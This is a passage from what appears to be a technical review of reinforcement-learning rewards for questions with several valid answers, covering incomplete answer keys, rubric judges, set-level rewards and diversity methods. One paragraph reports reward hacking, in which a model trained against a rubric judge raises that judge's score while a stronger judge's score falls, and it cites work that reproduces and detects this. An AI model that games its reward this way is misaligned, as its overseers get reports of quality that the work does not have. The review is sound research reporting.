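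The same imbalance seems to occur in practice. Among failed items from a deployed system that writes school test questions, an automatic grader attributed 316 to missing answers in the key and 33 to wrong ones. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the grader repeated its verdict only 25% of the time when it was rerun on failed open-ended items.

To measure how much incomplete answer keys harm training, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write keys for 2,400 synonym questions. The keys contained only 51% of the words in the dictionary's answers. They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B to give one synonym per question, rewarding one copy according to the model-written keys and the other according to the dictionary. They repeated the experiment with rules about whole numbers from 1 to 100, where a program can compute every valid answer. For these questions, the model-written keys contained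 93% of the valid answers.

| Task | Before training | Model-written key | Reference key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 points |
| Numbers | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 1.9 points |

The copy trained with the reference key did better in all six paired runs of each task. The 1.9-point gap is a real loss of accuracy, because the reference contains every valid number. The 18.5-point gap is harder to interpret, because the dictionary is incomplete and also served as the test, which favours the copy trained on it. Training on flawed keys can even lower a strong model's score against the dictionary. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 74.0% to 70.1% after training on the model-written synonym keys.

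Most of the damage on synonyms seems to have come from wrong words in the keys rather than missing ones. After training on the model-written keys, 17.9% of the answers that those keys rewarded were wrong according to the dictionary. Valid words missing from the keys did not become rarer among the model's valid answers, though the researchers had predicted they would. Training made only one pass through the data, so a longer run might have eliminated these words. Because the models gave one word at a time, the experiment doesn't show how flawed keys affect the completeness of lists.

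### Testing a verifier on a known correct answer

A developer who has one answer that is certainly correct can use it as a simple check on verifiers, discarding any that reject it. Chen and colleagues tried this on test suites that language models had written for 164 programming problems. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the best suites overall, but they rejected 58% of correct programs. The 39% of its suites that accepted the reference solution rejected only 1.4% of other correct programs.

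Across seven models, the test suites that passed the check rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of suites passed. A suite can also pass by accepting every program, as a quarter of the passing suites from Mistral 7B did.

Repairing test suites wastes fewer of them. The models usually chose useful inputs but got the expected outputs wrong, so Chen and colleagues ran the reference solution and copied its outputs into the tests. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. False rejections were more common, at 6% to 16%, when the correct programs came from other model families. Both methods need a reference solution, which a developer may not have.

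The check would probably work less well on lists. A test suite that accepts one correct program usually accepts others too, but a key that contains answer a may still lack b, c and d. If a key has a 50% chance of containing each of four valid answers, a key that passes the check for answer a still has an average recall of only 62.5%.

### Checklists for tasks without a finite key

Many tasks have no finite answer key, since nobody can write down everything that good medical advice might include. Developers often use rubrics for such tasks. A language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion $k$, recording $s_k=1$ if it does and 0 if not. With weights $w_k$, the reward is

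$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

If every criterion names something to include, the rubric score is a weighted form of recall. The rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied were close to this, with 90.2% of the weight on things a response should contain and 8.6% on correctness or avoiding something. The model they trained on medical questions gave more complete but less accurate responses, and the average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

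Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared rewards under otherwise identical conditions. One reward gave credit to an answer only if it contained no unsupported sentence. Another gave credit only for covering the points in a rubric. A third combined the two with a small bonus for relevance. Two language models independently wrote versions of each rubric and another model merged them, which reduces the risk of missing a point. The table shows the results on long factual answers, with coverage on a scale from 0 to 1.

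| Model | Reward | Answers fully supported | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None (starting model) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
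| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The support-only results are some of the most direct evidence that a reward can cause omissions. The support-only reward resembles a verifier that rejects any list with a wrong item. Under it, both models said less and covered fewer of the required points, even though the researchers penalised answers that were too short to judge. However, the training questions did not have single recorded answers, so the results support only part of the case against single-answer training.

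Training on rubrics improved coverage in both models. Training with the combined reward kept about half of that gain, and the resulting answers were fully supported more often than the starting model's. The coverage scores come from rubrics built in the same way as those used in training, so they may overstate how well the rubric-trained models do. The rubric-only Qwen model also scored higher than the starting model on a separate benchmark with its own checklists (0.159 compared with 0.126).

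Longer training gives a model more opportunity to exploit the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and scored its responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) can reliably produce this divergence by planting a known bias in the judge.

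Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On science questions, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% when they dropped about half of the criteria, compared with 50.4% without the change. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

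Rubrics can also change as the model does. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with rubrics that the developers kept updating, and the agent beat other open research agents on long reports. That comparison was between entire systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

A developer can also train the judge to detect incomplete answers. Zhao and colleagues found that existing evaluators were barely better than chance at this, then trained a reward model on labels for completeness. Among correct decisions, it rated a complete justification above an incomplete one 69% of the time, compared with 59% for an otherwise matched model trained on whether the decision was correct. Even the better model was wrong in nearly a third of comparisons, which makes it a weak basis for a reward.

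*Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a penalty for padding by combining rubric recall with precision in an $F_\beta$ score. Precision is the share of the response that is correct and necessary, so a model can't make up for a page of filler by covering more criteria. But if the judge treats a true and useful point as unnecessary because the rubric doesn't mention it, the model loses reward for including it, just as it does with an incomplete answer key.

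## Training experiments that accept several answers

Some teams have trained models on questions with several accepted answers, and a few also trained a second copy of the model on the same questions with only one accepted answer, for comparison. Accepting more answers usually helped, but often only part of the benefit came from models learning to give complete answers.

### A puzzle solver with more solutions to aim for

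*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of accepted solutions most systematically. It used supervised training on a small network of about 7 million parameters, not a language model. The network starts from random numbers that represent a guess and adjusts them step by step to lower a learned score, called the energy. Because the starting numbers are random, repeated runs can reach different solutions.

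One of their puzzles is N-Queens, in which the model must place eight queens on an 8-by-8 board so that no queen attacks another. The board starts with one to three queens in place, and there may be several ways to add the rest. The researchers limited how many valid solutions each training example could use. During training, a program compared the model's attempt with the closest of these solutions and corrected the differences.

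| Solutions available per training example | Solved in one run | Distinct solutions found in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| All | 100% | 97.9% |

Training on more solutions to each puzzle improved accuracy as well as coverage. With only one solution, the program corrects an attempt towards it even when the attempt was close to a different valid solution. A board halfway between two solutions usually breaks the rules, which may be why the model also failed more often when trained on one solution.

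The one-solution condition differs slightly from single-answer data because the puzzle's other solutions apparently stayed in the training set as separate examples, so the model still saw them one at a time. Removing them might have done more harm. The figures come from a single training run per condition. On a second puzzle, colouring the points of a graph, the effect was much smaller, with coverage of 86.1% for one solution and 88–90% for two or more.

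Accepting the closest solution could let all the attempts at a puzzle drift towards the same solution. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped the program from reusing a solution until it had assigned 75% of the solutions. The high coverage is due to this rule as well as the larger choice of solutions.

### Three answers in one response

Puri and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a language model, Qwen3-8B. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, trains the model to reason about several candidates and then give exactly $K$ different answers, usually three. If $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of valid answers, the reward for the answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ is the number that are valid:

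$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*].$$

If any two answers are the same, the whole response earns nothing.

A second version also asks for a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for each answer, and subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidences:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = R - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]\bigr)^2.$$

If an answer is valid with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$. This is lowest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. Suppose it lists tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3, and only the first two are valid. The penalty is $(0.36+0.49+0.09)/3 \approx 0.31$, so the reward is 1.69.

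The experiments used three datasets, each suited to several answers for a different reason. DDXPlus describes patients' symptoms and medical history, and its answer key lists every condition that fits. HotPotQA-Modified has questions with one recorded answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it, so the model has to guess. MBPP consists of short programming exercises, and many different programs can pass the tests for each one.

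The fairest comparison gives every model the same request for three answers. These are the results for the version without confidences.

| Dataset | Measure | Untrained | Trained on single answers | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Correct answers | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Diagnosis | First answer correct | 24% | 42% | 42% |
| Questions | Correct answers | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
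| Questions | First answer correct | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| Programs | Correct answers | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Programs | First answer correct | 34% | 35% | 49% |

On diagnosis, single-answer training more than doubled the model's score for lists. Set training did better still, but single-answer training improved the score three quarters as much. This counts against the idea that single-answer training generally makes lists worse. The model may have gained from practice on medical cases and from learning to be brief. Its average response fell from 1,131 tokens before training to 695 after single-answer training. The limit was 1,536 tokens, so some of the untrained model's responses may have been cut off before it finished the list.

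In the version with confidences, by contrast, most of the improvement came from training on sets. The untrained model scored 0.41, the single-answer model 0.49 and the set-trained model 0.77. The benefit of single-answer training evidently depends on how the model is trained and prompted.

Set training did not reduce the accuracy of the first diagnosis. The single-answer model was right 50% of the time when asked for one diagnosis, but 42% of the time when asked for three. The set-trained model's first answer was also right 42% of the time, so the drop seems to come from asking for a list.

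### What the diagnosis score measures

Puri and colleagues define the score as the share of the three slots that hold a correct answer, but the programming scores must be counts, because some are above 1. The diagnosis scores may not fit the definition either. If 79% of the slots were correct but the first was correct only 42% of the time, the other two would have to be correct about 98% of the time, even though the model tends to put its most likely answer first. Either the test of the first answer is stricter or the score is not simply the share of correct slots. The three models rank in the same order either way.

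The score does not measure recall under any of these readings. One patient in the paper has nine valid diagnoses, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, bronchitis and several heart conditions. The set-trained model answered pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Two of its three answers are correct, but its recall is only 22%. Three correct answers would have given a recall of 33%.

Longer lists included more of the valid diagnoses. When the researchers trained models to give two, three, four or five answers, 78%, 68%, 65% and 62% of the answers were correct, respectively. Lists of two therefore had about 1.6 correct diagnoses on average, and lists of five had about 3.1. The 68% for lists of three is lower than the 79% in the main results, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figures. But a developer still has to choose the number of answers in advance, and the right number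 varies from patient to patient.

On the incomplete questions, a list can contain at most one right answer, so the score is the share of lists that contain it. Set training raised this share from 20% to 27%. The improvement comes from listing several guesses in case one is right, which is useful but different from finding several valid answers.

The gains on programs were larger, but they are weak evidence about completeness because a user needs only one working program. The researchers counted two programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differed. In one example, the model had to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of its three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate values they store.

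The set-trained model also used less computation. It listed three diagnoses in 677 tokens, while the single-answer model used 1,191 tokens to give three in separate responses. When both models produced 30 diagnoses per patient, the set-trained model gave about eight different ones and the single-answer model about four.

The confidence term worked well on diagnosis, where the average gap between the stated chance that a list contained a valid answer and the actual rate fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On the incomplete questions, the gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model still gave three confidences that added up to about 1, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time.

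### Finding valid answers that the key lacks

Training a model on sets of answers requires data that lists several answers per question, but most question datasets record only one. *A²Search* adds the missing answers automatically, then trains search agents on the expanded answer keys. It started with 49,938 questions from three existing training sets.

Five search models each answered every question 16 times, which gave about four million attempts. The developers discarded answers that matched the recorded one. If a model never found the recorded answer to a question, they also discarded all its answers to that question, since it probably couldn't answer it at all. Four language models then judged whether the pages behind each remaining answer supported it, and an answer needed at least three votes to be accepted. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 accepted answers. Finally,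 another model merged different forms of the same answer, such as "five" and "5".

This process found additional answers for 19% of the questions. The rate was 27.6% in MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, 19.3% in Natural Questions and 7.2% in 2Wiki. These are unusually direct estimates of how often a single-answer key is incomplete. They could be too low, because the process misses any valid answer that none of the five models gave. They could also overstate how often a user would be worse off with only one answer, because some additional answers differ from the recorded one only in precision. For one question about where a person died, the recorded answer is Constantinople and the additional one is a palace in Constantinople. Other additional answers are substantively different. For example, a question about the owner of a singer's record label could be answered with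 Warner or Sony, because the singer released music with labels belonging to both.

The developers rewarded the agents with a version of F1 and trained a control, SinSearch, on the same questions with only the recorded answers. On four benchmarks of linked questions, the 7-billion-parameter set-trained agent had an average F1 of 48.4, compared with 44.4 for the control. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 43.1 and 35.8. The set-trained agents scored higher even though longer lists usually lower the score on these benchmarks, where most questions have one recorded answer.

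AmbigQA is a better test of completeness. Human annotators collected its answers, an average of 2.1 per question, and neither agent trained on it.

| Agent | Attempts | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, 3 billion parameters | 1 | 38.2 | 32.8 |
| Control, 3 billion | 3 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Set-trained, 3 billion | 1 | 43.1 | 38.2 |
| Control, 7 billion | 1 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| Control, 7 billion | 3 | 45.1 | 39.8 |
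| Set-trained, 7 billion | 1 | 48.1 | 43.2 |

Three attempts raised the larger control's recall by only 1.4 points, so the extra attempts must mostly have repeated earlier answers or added wrong ones. The set-trained agent found more in a single attempt. But the control used a different prompt and learned to give one answer per attempt, which limits its recall on any question with several answers. The experiment doesn't show what the control would have done if asked for a full list.

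The set-trained agent's lists were also short, averaging 1.5 answers per question across all the benchmarks. It still missed more than half of the annotated answers on AmbigQA, although some may be differences in wording, since the score requires an exact match with a recorded form of the answer.

### Selecting every correct option

Multiple-choice questions with several correct options give the model the candidate answers. In *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to select every correct option out of four. Questions in the MC-TACO dataset are about everyday events, such as what a boy did after leaving a pond, where "dried off", "went home" and "had a bath" are all correct. MMLU-Multi covers academic subjects, but GPT-4o mini generated its answer sets, so they may contain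 mistakes.

The reward for the answer is 1 for exactly the right set, −0.5 for a set that lacks some correct options but contains no wrong ones, and −1 for anything else. This slightly favours leaving out uncertain options. Suppose a model is certain of option A and thinks B is also correct with probability $q$. Choosing A alone earns $1-1.5q$ on average, and choosing both earns $2q-1$. Adding B is better only if $q$ is above 57%.

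The table shows how often each model selected exactly the right set.

| Training | MC-TACO, Qwen | MC-TACO, Llama | MMLU-Multi, Qwen | MMLU-Multi, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.9% | 48.2% | 40.4% |
| SFT | 71.4% | 61.3% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| GRPO | 82.2% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| EARS | 89.2% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 54.5% |

SFT on full sets of answers helped a great deal, and GRPO with a set-level reward helped more. EARS, the new method, changes how GRPO computes advantages. It gives more weight to responses in which the model was less certain of its tokens when calculating the group's average and standard deviation, and reduces this weighting as training goes on. It also adds a reward for reasoning that resembles that of four stronger models.

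Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the weighting, which they say gives uncertain responses more influence and so makes the model explore longer. The formula does not obviously have this effect. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct. Its advantage under ordinary GRPO is 2.6. Under EARS's initial weighting, its advantage is 1.2 if it is the most uncertain of the eight and 9.0 if it is the most certain, because giving a correct response more weight also raises the average it is compared with. The reason for the improvement is unclear.

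The experiment also tested whether training on one dataset improves results on the other. Qwen trained with GRPO on MMLU-Multi got 63.5% of MC-TACO right, compared with 18.7% for the untrained model, and EARS raised this to 78.5%. Training on MC-TACO had little or no benefit on MMLU-Multi. Qwen scored 48.0% after GRPO, about the same as without training, and 51.3% with EARS. Training may have taught the model that several options can be correct, which would help on MC-TACO, but it couldn't supply the academic knowledge that MMLU-Multi requires.

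All these models were trained on full sets of answers, so the study does not compare them with models trained on single answers. Selecting from four options is also more like judging answers than listing them, and judging is easier for language models.

### Rewarding a list against everyone's suggestions

When someone on Reddit asks for films like *Arrival*, several people reply with different titles. Researchers commonly turn each reply into a separate training example. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with ReMaRk, which pools all the replies to a request and rewards a list of 20 titles for each one that anyone suggested.

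Suppose five people each suggest two films, with no overlap, and a model's list contains both films from two of them. Under the usual method, the list gets two hits if the program picks one of those two people and none otherwise. With pooled replies, it always gets four. In the real film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variation in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons between eight lists, every list got the same score and the model learned nothing. Pooling lowered that share to 12%.

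The researchers tested seven models with 2 to 35 billion parameters on films, and some of those models on books and music. After 2,000 training steps, pooling raised the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the list by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. For the largest model on films, the share rose from 24.7% to 26.2%. Pooling also needed only 25–53% as many steps to reach the score that the usual method reached after 2,000 steps.

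The difference shrank when the researchers trained both versions until neither improved. On films it was 0.1 points for the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which could be chance, and 0.8 points for the one with 4 billion. It also shrank on ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions that about 100 people answered. The version trained on pooled answers led by 3.7 points after 250 steps, but the version trained on one person's answers at a time later caught up on the test questions.

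This fits a proof by Li and colleagues that averaging the reward over all the people leaves the expected update unchanged and only removes noise, as long as the scale of the advantages is fixed. ReMaRk's pooled reward is not exactly this average, but it performed about as well. If every valid answer appears somewhere in the data, recording them in separate examples mainly slows training down. The result doesn't apply to answers missing from the data, which are the more worrying case for single-answer training.

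Both the data and the reward mattered. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher after ReMaRk than after SFT on the pooled titles, and 5.5 points higher than after DPO.

A film can suit a request even if nobody on Reddit mentioned it, so the scores understate how many good suggestions the lists contain. Two language models that had not seen the replies also judged the 9-billion-parameter model's lists. The share of titles they rated as suitable was about one percentage point higher after pooling, so the extra hits apparently did not make the other suggestions worse. Every list had about 20 titles, so the experiment did not test when a model should stop.

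### Keeping variety across separate attempts

Two other methods leave the request for a single answer as it is and try to keep repeated attempts from converging. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO), the method that Lochab and colleagues propose after their toy experiment on collapse, adds a penalty for an uneven split among correct answers. If $Z$ is the total probability of the correct answers, $q$ is the way the model divides that probability among them and $u$ is an even division, the objective is

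$$\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only a model that is always correct and gives every correct answer equally often reaches the maximum.

UCPO gives rarer correct answers a larger share of the reinforcement. In the film example, the correct films A, B and C are at 50%, 30% and 10%. If each appears once in a group, GRPO reinforces all three equally, while UCPO with $\tau=0.5$ gives A 23% of the total reinforcement, B 28% and C 49%. UCPO can't reinforce an answer that doesn't appear in the group.

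Lochab and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Attempts | GRPO | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 | 41.8% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64 | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 34.1% | 33.9% |
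| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 68.4% | 73.2% |

All three models solved more problems when given 64 attempts at each. The smallest model's single-attempt score fell by two points, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. The largest improvement on any benchmark was 13 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, which is equivalent to four of the benchmark's 30 problems. The correct solutions also became more varied. The share of equations that appeared in only one correct solution to a problem rose from 18.2% to 21.5%.

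Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change how much training each question receives. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the probability $p$ of a correct answer. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise $\log p$, whose gradient is larger by a factor of $1/p$, so hard questions count for more. The gradient also has a direct connection to repeated attempts:

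$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains only for success in one attempt. MaxRL also trains for success within two, three or more attempts, up to a limit set by the group size.

MaxRL requires only a small change to GRPO's code. When calculating an answer's advantage, it divides by the average of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL. If 15 are correct, each has an advantage of 0.26 under GRPO and 0.07 under MaxRL. MaxRL therefore gives little weight to questions that the model already answers reliably.

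Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs, and matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With many sampled attempts and a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. On a model with 360 million parameters, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO at first but overtook it after about 30 passes through the same school mathematics problems. Its success rate over many attempts also fell much less than GRPO's.

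MaxRL does not control how a model divides its probability among the correct answers to one question. In the film example, A would still receive more reinforcement than C. MaxRL's improvement in pass@k must come largely from shifting training effort between questions, whereas UCPO changes the balance among correct answers to the same question.

Both methods reduce the narrowing that often follows RLVR, but the main tests use mathematics problems with a single final answer, and neither study asked a model for a list.

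### Larger models, open-ended lists and unfamiliar tasks

The language models in the set-training experiments had 2 to 35 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. The most direct comparison of single-answer and set training was at 8 billion. Pooling Reddit replies helped about as much at 35 billion parameters as at 2 billion, which is some reason to expect the benefit to continue in larger models. This result doesn't show how a frontier model would respond to a set-level reward, because both versions in that experiment had access to every reply.

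The tasks also avoid much of the difficulty of an open-ended list. Multi-Answer RL tells the model how many diagnoses to give, ReMaRk always targets 20 titles, and the multiple-choice questions show all the options. Only the search agents in *A²Search* had to decide how many answers to write, and they usually wrote one or two. An experiment closer to real use would mix questions that have one valid answer with questions that have fifty, without telling the model which is which, and measure recall against the full set of valid answers.

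The transfer tests used tasks similar to the training tasks. The search agents were trained on one kind of factual question and tested on another. The multiple-choice models were tested across two datasets in the same format, with good results in only one direction. None of these experiments tested, for example, whether a model trained to list diagnoses could also list every fault in a program. If set training does not transfer between such different tasks, developers would need reliable answer keys for each kind of list users want.
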